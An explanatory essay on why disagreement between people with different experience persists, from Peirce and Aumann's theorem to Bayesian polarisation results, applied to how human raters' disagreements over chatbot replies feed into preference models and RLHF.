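# Persistent Disagreement Among People With Different Experience, and What It Means for Rater Agreement

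## What counts as persistent disagreement, among inquirers and among raters?

People with different experiences often judge the same matter differently, and some of their disagreements survive long discussion. Philosophers who study the epistemology of disagreement ask what a person should believe after learning that someone apparently just as competent believes otherwise. Disagreement also matters to companies that build AI chatbots, which pay raters (often called annotators) to judge the chatbots' replies and use those judgments in training. When two raters disagree, the company has to decide whether one of them made a mistake or whether they would still disagree after checking their judgments.

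A disagreement is persistent if it remains after the parties have shared what evidence they can and have had time to correct slips. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that a former colleague keeps sending her messages and opens a new account each time she blocks him. The chatbot replies that she could write back once, calmly, to say how the messages make her feel and ask him to stop, and that she should keep copies of everything. Two raters, Ines and Paul, have to say whether this reply is harmful. Ines went through something similar some years ago, and every answer she sent brought more messages. She marks the reply harmful. Paul, who has never been harassed, finds it polite and practical and marks it safe. Ines then describes what happened to her, Paul points to the advice about keeping copies, and both reread the reply. Neither changes their label, so their disagreement is persistent.

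Ines and Paul are invented, but there is evidence for the kind of difference they start from. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, asked 17,280 people in the United States to rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. They found that people who had themselves been harassed were more likely to call a comment toxic. People who regularly saw others targeted were less likely to, possibly because they had grown used to such comments. Their odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.78 times those of other participants, with other factors held constant. Participants rated each comment alone and never discussed it, so the study bears on the labels Ines and Paul first gave, not on their failure to agree afterwards.

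Raters who have had an experience may not draw on it when they rate. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) had 104 raters judge ambiguous posts about immigration, religion and gender. Those recruited for relevant experience gave about the same harm ratings as the rest. But raters who first had a short guided conversation about their own connection to the theme gave higher harm ratings on average (3.12 against 2.78 on a five-point scale) and agreed less. The researchers acknowledge that some of the rise may come from raters guessing the hoped-for result, though a shared guess should have increased agreement. So in the example, it matters that Ines has her own history in mind as she reads.

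### Evidence, odds and peers

An inquirer is anyone trying to find out whether something is true, as Ines and Paul are when they ask whether writing back would bring this woman more messages. Evidence is anything relevant to the answer, such as her remark about the new accounts. Private evidence is evidence that a person has but cannot fully share. For example, Ines can tell Paul that the messages kept coming, but she cannot give him her memory of how their tone changed after she answered.

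In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018), any difference in confidence between inquirers may count as disagreement, even if they don't give opposite yes-or-no answers. Confidence runs from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A person's prior is their confidence in a claim before taking in a piece of evidence, and their posterior is their confidence afterwards. If Paul thinks it 20% likely that writing back would make things worse, and 33% likely after reading about the new accounts, his prior is 0.2 and his posterior is 0.33. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours the claim, is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the ratio is 2 if men who would respond to an answer with more messages are twice as likely to open new accounts as men who would stop.

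Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, connects the three quantities. It takes its simplest form in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. The rule is then

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

or, writing C for the claim and E for the evidence,

P(C | E) / P(not C | E) = (P(C) / P(not C)) × (P(E | C) / P(E | not C)).

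A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. An inquirer with several pieces of evidence multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio for each piece in turn. The inquirer calculates each ratio given the evidence already counted, because otherwise the same information could count twice.

Ines and Paul can disagree without either of them miscalculating, as some made-up figures show. Both start at odds of 1/4 that writing back would make things worse, and both give the new accounts a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises their odds to 1/2, a probability of 0.33. Ines also remembers a man who behaved in much the same way, and she gives that memory a ratio of 4. Her odds rise to 2, a probability of 0.67. Paul has only her description of the man. He believes her but cannot tell how closely the two cases match, so he gives her description a ratio of 1.5. His odds rise to 3/4, a probability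 of 0.43. Talking has moved him towards her view, but she now thinks writing back would probably make things worse, and he still thinks it probably would not.

If two raters each call a reply harmful when they think it would more likely than not make things worse, they will give opposite labels at confidences of 0.49 and 0.51 but the same label at 0.51 and 0.99, so their labels don't show how far apart they are. An inquirer who finds the evidence evenly balanced can suspend judgment, but a rater whose form offers only "harmful" and "safe" has to pick one. The encyclopedia entry similarly distinguishes disagreeing about what to believe from disagreeing about what to do, since a doctor who cannot tell whether surgery or medication is better must still treat the patient somehow.

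How far Paul should move depends partly on whether he regards Ines as his epistemic peer, someone as well informed and as able to judge the question as he is. Two weather forecasters with the same data and equally good records are peers about the weekend's weather. Philosophers often use a stricter, idealised notion. As Feldman and Warfield (2010) explain it in *Disagreement*, peers literally share all their evidence and are equally good at interpreting it, a condition that real people rarely if ever meet exactly. Ines and Paul don't meet it while she has evidence she cannot share with him. On a looser reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives, peers need only be equally likely to get the answer right, and one person's advantages can make up for the other's. Paul might have read hundreds of accounts of harassment, while Ines has lived through one case. They could also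 disagree about whether that makes them peers.

### What raters do, and how their choices train a chatbot

Raters usually either label a single item, as Ines and Paul did, or read two responses to the same message and pick the better one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a common five-point scale for the second task, which runs from a strong preference for one response, through a tie, to a strong preference for the other. Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which had no option for a tie. Even with eight points, developers reduced each rating to a choice between the two responses before training on it.

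The best-known way of training on such choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026) describes in four steps in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. First, raters rank responses by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, where several raters have judged the same responses, developers combine their judgments, for instance by majority. Third, developers train a preference model, also called a reward model, which scores responses. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater would prefer one response to the other. Fourth, the chatbot produces responses, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Suppose Ines prefers a response advising the woman not to answer the man, while Paul and a third rater prefer the one advising her to write back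 calmly. If the developers keep only the majority choice, the preference model learns to score the advice to write back higher, and the chatbot becomes more likely to give it. Some newer methods train the chatbot directly on the choices, without a separate preference model, but they too start from what raters preferred.

Chatbots now supply many of the judgments that people used to give. According to Lambert, outsiders do not know the balance between human and machine judgments in the latest models, but leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Anthropic states in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers for preference selection and safety evaluation.

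### Four reasons why two people may differ

One of them may have slipped. Paul could have skimmed past the sentence about the new accounts, or clicked the wrong button. Taking more care makes such slips rarer, and Paul would correct his label if someone showed him the sentence. Other mistakes recur because the rater has misunderstood the task. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, examined 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. They fitted a simple set of rules to each person's labels and compared it with rules fitted to experts' labels. Some raters were marking a conversation unsafe because the user had written something harmful, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's response. A rater with that misunderstanding would give the same wrong label tomorrow, but would presumably correct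 it once someone pointed to the instructions.

The question may be unclear. "Harmful" could mean likely to lead to harm or hurtful to read, so Ines and Paul may each be correctly answering a different question. In the same conversations, some raters marked a response unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of objecting to what the user had said. The experts called such responses safe, but the instructions did not say whether changing the subject was good enough. Clearer wording can remove disagreements like this one, but Oesterling and colleagues point out that clarifying a safety policy often means making a choice about values, so what looks like vague wording can hide a real difference over what matters.

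Two people can also understand the question the same way but have different evidence, or interpret the same evidence differently. The figures above describe such a case. More information should help, and often does. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) separates reducible disagreement, which shrinks as raters get more context, expertise or time, from irreducible disagreement, which stays constant. Private evidence is hard to place in either category. Paul might well change his mind if he had it, but nobody can put it into the instructions.

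The remaining disagreements are about values and tastes. Suppose Ines and Paul came to agree that writing back has a 30% chance of making things worse. Ines might still think a chatbot should never suggest something so risky to a frightened person, while Paul might think an adult should be free to weigh the risk for herself. Neither would be wrong about the facts, and learning more about the man might not bring them to agree, though argument sometimes changes what people value. There is even less reason to expect agreement on matters of taste, such as whether the response should be brisk or warm.

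We have a rough idea of how often each reason for disagreement comes up when raters choose between two responses. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two collections of more than 10,000 pairs each. Raters' preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in one collection and 24% in the other, and the researchers read samples of those pairs to work out why. Disagreement on a single pair could have several causes.

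| Apparent cause of the split | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| A request open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response, which raters missed or weighed differently | 14% | 24% |

Style accounts for more of these splits than mistakes do. But the researchers inferred the causes from the text without going back to the raters, so we can't tell from the percentages how many raters would have stood by their choice. Most of the requests were also everyday ones, unlike a message about harassment.

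A dissenting label alone does not show why the rater dissented. Developers have often assumed that a rater who disagrees with the majority is wrong. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) object in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that such a rater may belong to the community at issue and know more about the context than the others, in which case the average label is the one to distrust. A better test is whether the rater would stand by the judgment on a second look. A judgment that the same rater would not repeat, or would withdraw on reflection, is a rater error. Two raters have a lasting difference if each would give the same judgment again, even with the task properly explained.

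A lasting difference between two raters is not enough for persistent disagreement, because they may never have spoken to each other. Rating projects rarely arrange a conversation like the one between Ines and Paul. For *DisaBench* (2026), a test of how chatbots handle disability, pairs of raters marked 525 responses as harmful or safe and disagreed on 143. A fifth rater then decided the disputed ones, marking 57 harmful and 86 safe. These decisions gave every response a label but could not show whether the original raters would have come to agree.

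The case of Ines and Paul raises three questions. Why would careful people still disagree after telling each other what they can? Do real raters disagree in this way, or do most of their differences come from slips and unclear instructions? If some differences last, should a preference model represent them or average them into a single score?

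## Why might people with different experience be expected to agree in the end?

A well-known argument for expecting agreement starts from the premise that no two people ever observe quite the same thing. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, in *Of Reality*, a manuscript of 1872, imagined two people looking at an inkstand on a table. Each sees it from their own seat. They can change places, but by then time has passed, so neither gets the observation the other had. Peirce concluded that observations are private to each person and each moment. The two people share the conclusion that there is an inkstand on the table, but each has reached it from different appearances.

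Peirce found the same thing in astronomy, where people are used to being precise. When two astronomers at different observatories record the instant the moon hides a certain star, they record different facts, because each fact concerns one observatory. Yet astronomers of his day agreed that the sun is 92 or 93 million miles away, though one relied on Venus crossing the sun's disk, another on Mars, and another on experiments with light combined with observations of Jupiter's moons. On Peirce's account, observations vary with each observer's relation to the thing, but conclusions agree because reasoning separates out the constant element, which depends on the thing itself. The astronomers can do this for the hidden star because they know where the observatories are and can correct for the distance between them. It is much harder for someone who doesn't know how their own position has affected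 what they noticed.

Six years later, in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), he defined truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". People who measure the speed of light by different methods may get different results at first, but their results converge as each person improves the method. He allowed that stubbornness could postpone agreement indefinitely, and that everyone might accept a falsehood for as long as humanity exists. The true opinion would still be the one that investigation would reach if someone carried it far enough. No actual disagreement, however old, could therefore refute his view, so it gives little help in predicting whether two particular people will ever agree.

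In *Of Reality*, Peirce wrote that disputes among people who investigate properly come to an end. He then added that this is at least "the assumption upon which we go" in entering a discussion, since an investigation that never settled opinion would be useless to us. That is a reason to hope for agreement, or to act as if it will come, but it does not show that it will. He cannot support the assumption by appealing to real things that everyone observes, because he held that calling things real and saying that observations lead inquirers to one conclusion state the same fact. He also assumed that enough evidence could be found on any clear question. He answered the objection that much of history is lost for good by saying that, a few years earlier, nobody would have expected to learn what the stars are made of.

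### Learning from the same observations

Probability theory includes proofs that people who start with different beliefs will come to agree, but only under certain conditions. The American statistician Leonard Savage showed that a person who follows Bayes' rule will almost certainly become very confident of the truth, given enough relevant observations. Suppose two friends, Nora and Malik, know that a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time. Nora is 99% confident that it favours heads, and Malik is 99% confident that it favours tails. Each head multiplies a person's odds that the coin favours heads by a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail multiplies them by 2/3. If the coin does favour heads, 100 tosses will produce about 60 heads and 40 tails, which together multiply each person's odds by 1.5 to the power of 20, or about 3,325. Malik's odds that the coin favours heads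 rise from 1/99 to about 34, a probability of 0.97, while Nora's probability rises above 0.99999. Another hundred tosses like these would bring Malik's above 0.9999 too.

Taking logarithms makes it clear why their starting points matter less and less:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + sum of the log likelihood ratios.

The prior is one fixed term, while the sum gains a new term with every observation. Savage proved that the average term is positive when the claim is true, unless the observations are equally probable whether it is true or false. By the law of large numbers, the sum then almost certainly grows without limit. But a person whose prior is exactly zero stays at zero, because no likelihood ratio can raise odds of zero. The argument also depends on the truth being among the possibilities considered. Nora and Malik converge so neatly because they agree on how probable heads is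 under each possibility.

Savage's proof covers repeated, independent observations such as coin tosses. In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general theorem about the merging of opinions, which QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, explains in terms of two people watching the same endless stream of data. Call Nora's probabilities P and Malik's Q. The condition is that any event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q, so Nora has not ruled out anything that Malik thinks might happen. After they have both seen the first n observations, take the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event:

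largest difference over all events A of | P(A given the first n observations) − Q(A given the first n observations) |.

Malik assigns probability one to this difference shrinking to zero. If the condition also holds in the other direction, so that Malik and Nora assign probability zero to exactly the same events, then Nora does too. People who have ruled out different things at the start may never come to agree, however much evidence they share. Even where the theorem applies, it sets no limit on how long agreement takes.

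### Learning from each other's opinions

Both proofs assume that everyone has the same observations, but Peirce denied that people ever do. Two people can still benefit from each other's private evidence by telling each other what they believe. Suppose Nora and Malik want to know whether otters have returned to a river, and both start at even odds. Nora finds a dropping with a smell she would struggle to describe, and judges it four times as likely if there are otters as if there are not. Her odds rise to 4, a probability of 0.8. Malik watches the bank for three nights and sees nothing, which he judges twice as likely if there are no otters. His odds fall to 1/2, a probability of 0.33. If they could pool their evidence, the odds would be 1 × 4 × 1/2 = 2, a probability of 0.67.

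They can reach 0.67 without describing anything. Nora tells Malik that she is at 0.8. He knows that she started at even odds, so he can work out that her evidence had a likelihood ratio of 4, and he multiplies his own odds by 4. She multiplies hers by 1/2 after hearing his figure. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, defend this calculation as a general rule of thumb. If the two people's probabilities are p and q, both should move to

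pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

The more familiar method is to average the two probabilities, which would put Nora and Malik at 0.57. The problem with averaging is clearest when people agree. If two people had each reached 0.8 from separate evidence, averaging would leave them at 0.8, as though the second person's evidence added nothing, while the formula takes them to 0.94. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) credits Franz Dietrich with showing something similar for opinions about objective chances, namely that combining them with the formula effectively adds the other person's evidence to one's own.

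The formula can also give the wrong answer. If Nora and Malik were both at 0.8 because they had found the same dropping, moving to 0.94 would count it twice. If they shared a prior other than even odds, multiplying their posterior odds would count that prior twice, so they would have to divide by the prior odds once. Malik also has to trust Nora's judgment of the dropping, because he is relying on her likelihood ratio and cannot check it.

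### Why people with the same prior should end up agreeing

The otter example is a simple case of a more general result. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for a claim are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal, even if they rest on different evidence. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. The theorem applies to Nora and Malik's opinions after they have taken into account everything they've heard, so they can still start at 0.8 and 0.33.

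People can know each other's posteriors and still disagree, as Aumann showed with an example that can be adapted to cards. Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and the claim is that it is either 1 or 4. Nora learns whether the card is in the low pair (1 or 2) or the high pair (3 or 4). Malik learns only whether it is card 4. Each knows what sort of information the other gets. The card is in fact 1, so Nora gives the claim a probability of 1/2, and Malik, with three cards still possible, gives it 1/3. Nora can work out Malik's figure because she knows the card is not 4, and Malik can work out hers because it would be 1/2 for either pair. But Malik thinks the card might be 3, in which case Nora would not know whether his figure was 1/3 or 1, so their posteriors are not common knowledge.

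If they talk, they come to agree. Malik announces 1/3, so both know the card is not 4. Nora announces that she is still at 1/2. Malik now learns something from her figure, because if she had been looking at the high pair, she would know by now that the card was 3 and would have said 0. The card must be 1 or 2, so he moves to 1/2 too.

The proof of the theorem uses little more than averaging. If the posteriors are common knowledge, then it is also common knowledge that the truth lies in some set of possibilities F, where Nora's posterior is q whatever her private evidence and Malik's is r whatever his. The probability of the claim given F is an average of Nora's possible posteriors in F, which all equal q, so it is q. The same reasoning applied to Malik shows that it is r. Because they share a prior, they assign the claim the same probability given F, so q equals r. In the card example, F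 ends up as cards 1 and 2, and the probability is 1/2.

Reaching agreement can take several rounds. Aumann imagines two people who know nothing about a coin's bias and have each tossed it in private. One puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the other puts it at 1/3. If each knows that the other tossed once, they can infer one head and one tail, and both move to 1/2. But three heads in four tosses would also have led to 2/3. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, each may give more weight to their own figure, and they may still differ after the first exchange. They will agree if they keep exchanging revised figures. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that this works whenever each person has a finite number of possible pieces of evidence. They also constructed cases in which both people repeat the same conflicting figures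 for any chosen number of rounds and then suddenly agree, so an onlooker who stopped listening early would think the disagreement was permanent.

### Agreement without pooled evidence

Two people can agree without either learning what the other knows. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) describes Alice and Bob, who each privately toss a fair coin and then judge, in effect, how likely it is that their results differ. Both give a probability of 0.5, so they agree at once and have no reason to revise their estimates. If they had told each other their results, they would have known for certain whether the results differed.

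Alice would say 0.5 after either result, so Bob learns nothing from her saying it. If his coin landed heads 60% of the time, and both of them knew it, she would say 0.4 after heads and 0.6 after tails, and he could work out her result. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that, with probability one, a single exchange of opinions brings two people to the opinion they would have formed by sharing the evidence itself, so cases like the one with fair coins are rare. But their theorem requires people to state exact probabilities, because someone who says "probably" could have almost any evidence in mind. It also requires listeners to know which evidence would have led to each probability.

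Kong and Schoenebeck also show that agreement does mean people have pooled their evidence if their pieces of evidence are independent once the answer is fixed. The otter example meets this condition if, when there are otters, Nora is equally likely to find a dropping whether or not Malik sees an animal. In *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) proved a related result for cases where each piece of evidence is worth less to someone who already has the other. In these cases, people who are close to agreement are also close to the estimate they would reach by sharing everything. The coin results are the opposite, because each is useless alone but settles the answer when combined with the other.

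### Can people with the same prior still disagree?

A common prior is a strong assumption. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann admitted that his theorem might count against this view. People who respect each other's opinions often disagree, and they could not if they had common priors and trusted one another's reasoning. He did not think this settled the matter, because people may respect each other and still suspect each other of systematic bias.

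Some philosophers have used the theorem to argue that scientists who have disagreed in print for decades must have different priors, since they seem to know one another's opinions as well as anyone could and don't seem irrational. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, objects that the theorem requires more than a common prior. It must also be common knowledge which prior the two people share, that both follow Bayes' rule, that both update only on truths, and that anyone who knows something knows that they know it. He gives examples in which one of these conditions fails and the two people never come to agree.

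One of them uses the roll of a die, and the claim is that the number is even. Nora learns whether the roll is in the pair 1–2, 3–4 or 5–6, so her probability is always 1/2. Malik learns whether it is low (1 to 3) or high (4 to 6). When the roll is low, both think the die is fair, and Malik's probability is 1/3. When it is high, Malik has a different prior, which makes 5 four times as likely as any other number, and his probability is again 1/3. If the roll is 1, they have the same prior, they follow Bayes' rule, and their posteriors are common knowledge. But each would have given the same probability whatever the roll, so neither learns anything from the other's, and they still disagree. If it had been common knowledge that Malik thought the die was fair, his 1/3 would have shown that the roll was low, and they would have come to agree as they did over the cards.

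Lederman concedes that examples in which a person's prior depends on the roll of a die feel artificial, but the uncertainty they represent is ordinary, since people seldom know exactly what someone else would have believed on different evidence. In another of his examples, two people commonly know that they share a prior but not which one it is, and they remain at 2/3 and 1/2. In a third, a woman judging the size of distant rectangles cannot detect differences of less than 0.6 centimetres, so she may know something about a rectangle without knowing that she knows it. That is enough to keep her and a second person in disagreement, although they share a prior and both know what it is. So two sincere people can go on disagreeing even if they started from the same prior and neither is irrational.

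### When a peer has seen the same evidence

In all these cases, each person has evidence that the other lacks. Philosophers have argued more about epistemic peers who have examined the same evidence and still disagree. Kelly points out in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* that Aumann's theorem does not help there, because people with the same prior and the same evidence would have agreed from the start.

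David Christensen and Adam Elga defend the conciliatory view that a peer's disagreement is evidence that one has made a mistake. Elgin's *Persistent disagreement* gives an example that suits this view. Fred and George are equally good spellers, but Fred is sure that the word is "ignomineous" and George that it is "ignominious". Suppose each gets nine such words in ten right, and that one of them is right this time. The chance that Fred is right and George wrong is 0.9 × 0.1, and so is the chance of the reverse, so each should give his own spelling a probability of 0.5 until they check a dictionary. One version of the view, the Equal Weight View, gives a peer's opinion exactly as much weight as one's own. Elgin explains that Christensen thinks peers should lower their confidence but need not always give up the belief, while Richard Feldman thinks they should suspend judgment altogether.

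Kelly replies that the original evidence still counts. One of two peers may have weighed this evidence correctly and the other not, just as one of two equally good chess players can win a game. Which of them is reasonable then depends mostly on what the evidence supports. Someone who has examined it thoroughly and judged it correctly need not give up their belief only because a peer disagrees. This is often called the steadfast view.

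To support his position, Kelly imagines a student who works through all the arguments about a philosophical puzzle. In one world, the experts are evenly split. In another, they have the same arguments but all happen to find one side more convincing, for no deep reason. He thinks it would be strange for her to reach different conclusions in the two worlds. But his example stipulates that the unanimity is an accident. A real student could not assume that, so the experts' verdicts would give her some evidence of how well careful people judge such arguments, just as a second thermometer reading is evidence only if someone actually takes it.

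Elgin sees problems with both responses to disagreement. If peers keep their views, each must think that the other has reasoned badly without being able to say where, and they lose a chance to discover their own mistakes. If they suspend judgment, they must do so about the fate of the Neanderthals, the causes of the American Civil War and most of philosophy. Kelly's advice seems most plausible when someone can recheck the argument step by step, and least plausible in the spelling case, where Fred has little to consult except his own sense that the word looks right.

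The two views differ less than they seem to when people have different experience. Kelly accepts that one should give considerable weight to the opinion of someone with relevant evidence that one lacks, so he too could tell Nora and Malik to move towards each other. But it is hard to know when two people have the same evidence. Easwaran and colleagues give the example of two people who can tell male chicks from female ones by sight but cannot explain how. They look at the same chick, and one is 70% confident that it is male, while the other is 90% confident. They may be weighing the same cue differently, or one may be responding to something the other has not noticed, and neither can say which.

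## How can disagreement outlast any amount of shared evidence?

Nora and Malik came to agree about the coin because each toss meant the same thing to both of them. People often disagree about what a piece of evidence means. Suppose the woman who asked the chatbot for advice adds that the man's latest message was an apology. The man who harassed Ines used to apologise when he wanted an answer, so she thinks men who would respond to an answer with more messages are twice as likely to apologise as men who would stop. Paul thinks they are half as likely. For the claim that writing back would make things worse, Ines therefore gives the apology a likelihood ratio of 2, and Paul gives it 1/2. Her odds rise from 2 to 4, which takes her probability from 0.67 to 0.8. His odds fall from 3/4 to 3/8, which takes his probability from 0.43 to 0.27. They are further apart after reading the same sentence.

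Nielsen and Stewart's *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* gives the exact condition under which shared evidence polarises two people, meaning that the lower of their two opinions falls and the higher one rises. If both follow Bayes' rule and neither is already certain, this happens exactly when the likelihood ratio is below 1 for the person with the lower opinion and above 1 for the person with the higher one. This is because a ratio below 1 always lowers a person's odds and a ratio above 1 always raises them. The result covers any finite amount of evidence, since a hundred facts can be treated as one long fact with a single likelihood ratio.

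The same evidence can drive apart two people who start out equally confident in a claim. In a case that Nielsen and Stewart borrow from earlier work, retold here with otters, Nora is 10% confident that otters have returned to the river and Malik is 90% confident. Someone tosses a coin that both consider fair and unconnected with the river. The claim is that the coin and the river match, meaning either heads and otters or tails and no otters. Nora's probability for a match is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5, and Malik's is also 0.5. Then both see the coin land heads. The claim is now true only if there are otters, so Nora moves to 0.1 and Malik to 0.9. The likelihood ratio of heads was 1/9 for her and 9 for him. Tails would have moved them just as far apart, with Nora at 0.9 and Malik at 0.1.

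Their new disagreement comes from the old one about otters, which the toss has made relevant to a second claim. Two people may agree on a question only because nothing has yet connected it to something they disagree about.

### Why reasonable people read evidence in opposite ways

People can give the same evidence opposite likelihood ratios even if they agree on how such evidence comes about. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, describe two spectators, Alice and Bob, who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith has the white pieces and concludes that he is the stronger player, while Bob thinks Jones has them and concludes the opposite. The spectators' beliefs can move in opposite directions only because the state of the board depends on who is playing white as well as on who is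 stronger. In simulations for *Bayesian Belief Polarization* (2009), the same researchers found polarisation relatively common among the Bayesian models they considered.

Jern and colleagues use this idea to reinterpret a 1979 experiment. Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two fictional studies, one finding that it deters crime and one that it does not. Supporters became more confident that it deters crime, and opponents became less confident. Lord and his colleagues attributed this to biased reasoning. Jern and colleagues reply that participants might have assumed that researchers tend to find what they already believe, and that most researchers disagreed with the participants' own view.

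For example, suppose a supporter expects 30% of studies to find a deterrent effect if there is one, and 10% if there isn't. The favourable study then has a likelihood ratio of 3, and the unfavourable one has a ratio of 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, because the supporter expected most studies to find no effect whether or not there was one. Together, the two studies multiply the supporter's odds that the effect exists by 2.3. An opponent who thinks most researchers favour the death penalty can reach the opposite result by the same reasoning. So the participants could have been reasonable, though this doesn't show that they were. In a new experiment, Jern and colleagues found that people tended to revise their beliefs in the directions their analysis predicted.

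### Agreement or maximal disagreement

Nielsen and Stewart consider two people who share an endless stream of evidence that in the end settles every question they have. Blackwell and Dubins had proved that such people expect to agree eventually if neither has ruled out anything the other thinks possible. Nielsen and Stewart ask what happens when that condition holds only in part.

Suppose Malik is certain that a coin is fair. Nora is 70% confident that it is fair and 30% confident that it lands heads 60% of the time. Both think every finite sequence of heads and tails is possible, so neither will ever see a result they had ruled out. If the proportion of heads settles at 50%, Nora becomes convinced that the coin is fair, and they agree. If it settles at 60%, she becomes convinced that the coin is biased, while Malik continues to attribute the extra heads to luck. So before the first toss,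 Nora thinks there is a 70% chance that they will come to agree and a 30% chance that they will end up certain of incompatible conclusions.

The general law works in the same way. Nora's probabilities P can always be written as a mixture,

P = δP₁ + (1 − δ)P₂,

where P₁ gives zero to everything that Malik gives zero, and P₂ is certain of something to which Malik gives zero. In the example, δ is 0.7. Nora must then give probability δ to their opinions merging. She must give the remaining 1 − δ to the largest difference between their probabilities growing towards 1. She cannot expect anything in between, such as a lasting difference of 0.6. Malik, on the other hand, is certain that they will agree, because Nora has not ruled out anything he believes.

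Malik looks dogmatic, and in a case as simple as his, he could avoid the problem by giving a small probability to a biased coin. But Nielsen and Stewart argue that nobody can avoid ruling things out when there are too many possibilities. A coin's chance of heads could be any number between 0 and 1, and no one can give every one of those numbers a positive probability. Bayes' rule doesn't require two people to give zero probability to the same possibilities. They can also violate the condition with probabilities that seem close, such as 0 and 0.000001 for the same event, while 0.01 and 0.99 need not violate it.

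### When people are unsure what the signals mean

Disagreement can last even if neither person has ruled anything out. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) studies people who watch an endless series of public signals without knowing exactly how the signals relate to the truth. In its simplest model, the truth is one of two states and each signal takes one of two values. Most earlier models assumed that everyone knows how often each value appears in each state, but in this model each person has only an opinion about those frequencies.

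Suppose Nora and Malik want to know whether a new way of teaching reading works. Schools that try it report either improvement or no improvement. After enough reports, both know the long-run proportion that report improvement, which we can call ρ. Each of them had some idea in advance of how likely various proportions would be if the method works, and if it does not. A density, written f, measures how much probability a person puts near each value. Then

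limiting odds that the method works = prior odds × f(ρ if it works) / f(ρ if it does not).

This is Bayes' rule with the whole series of reports treated as one piece of evidence. Further reports confirm ρ but do not change the ratio. Nora and Malik will also make the same forecasts about future reports, which is the agreement that Blackwell and Dubins's theorem guarantees. They can still disagree about whether the method works, because no report directly shows whether it does.

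Suppose Nora starts at 1/3 and Malik at 2/3. Each is 99% sure that the reports are a good guide. Assuming they are, Nora expects between 69.5% and 70.5% of schools to report improvement if the method works, and between 29.5% and 30.5% if it does not. Malik expects between 71.5% and 72.5% if it works, and between 27.5% and 28.5% if it does not. Each gives a 1% chance that the reports mean nothing, in which case any proportion is as likely as any other.

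Suppose that 70% of schools report improvement. For Nora, the ratio of densities is about 9,900, and her probability rises above 0.999. For Malik, 70% falls outside both ranges, so the ratio is 1. He concludes that the reports mean nothing and stays at 2/3. At 72%, Malik becomes almost certain that the method works and Nora stays at 1/3. At 60%, neither probability changes. Whatever the proportion is, their probabilities end up about a third apart or more.

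Malik's reaction is extreme, but a similar reaction can be sensible. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that nuclear residue at three sites would look like strong evidence of a secret weapons programme, but if inspectors found it everywhere in the country, they would start to doubt their instruments.

Making the doubt smaller doesn't necessarily end the disagreement. Suppose Nora and Malik assign only a one-in-a-million chance to reports being meaningless, and narrow their ranges too. Nora is now almost certain that she will learn the truth. But Malik considers the proportions she expects almost impossible. His conclusion depends on the ratio of two tiny densities, which can stay at 1 however small both become. So each is almost certain that they will learn the truth and the other will not. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that for any model in which people are sure how signals work, there is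 some vanishingly small doubt that would produce lasting disagreement.

Whether a small doubt has this effect depends on how quickly a person's density falls as the proportion gets further from the one they expected. Suppose Nora and Malik both start at even odds that the method works. Nora expects 60% of schools to report improvement if it works and 40% if it does not, while Malik expects 80% and 20%. The proportion turns out to be 60%, which is 20 points from Malik's forecast if the method works and 40 points from his forecast if it does not. If his density falls as the inverse square of the distance, 60% is four times as probable if the method works. His probability that it works rises to 0.8 and stays there, even if he had been very sure of his two forecasts, while Nora's is close to 1.

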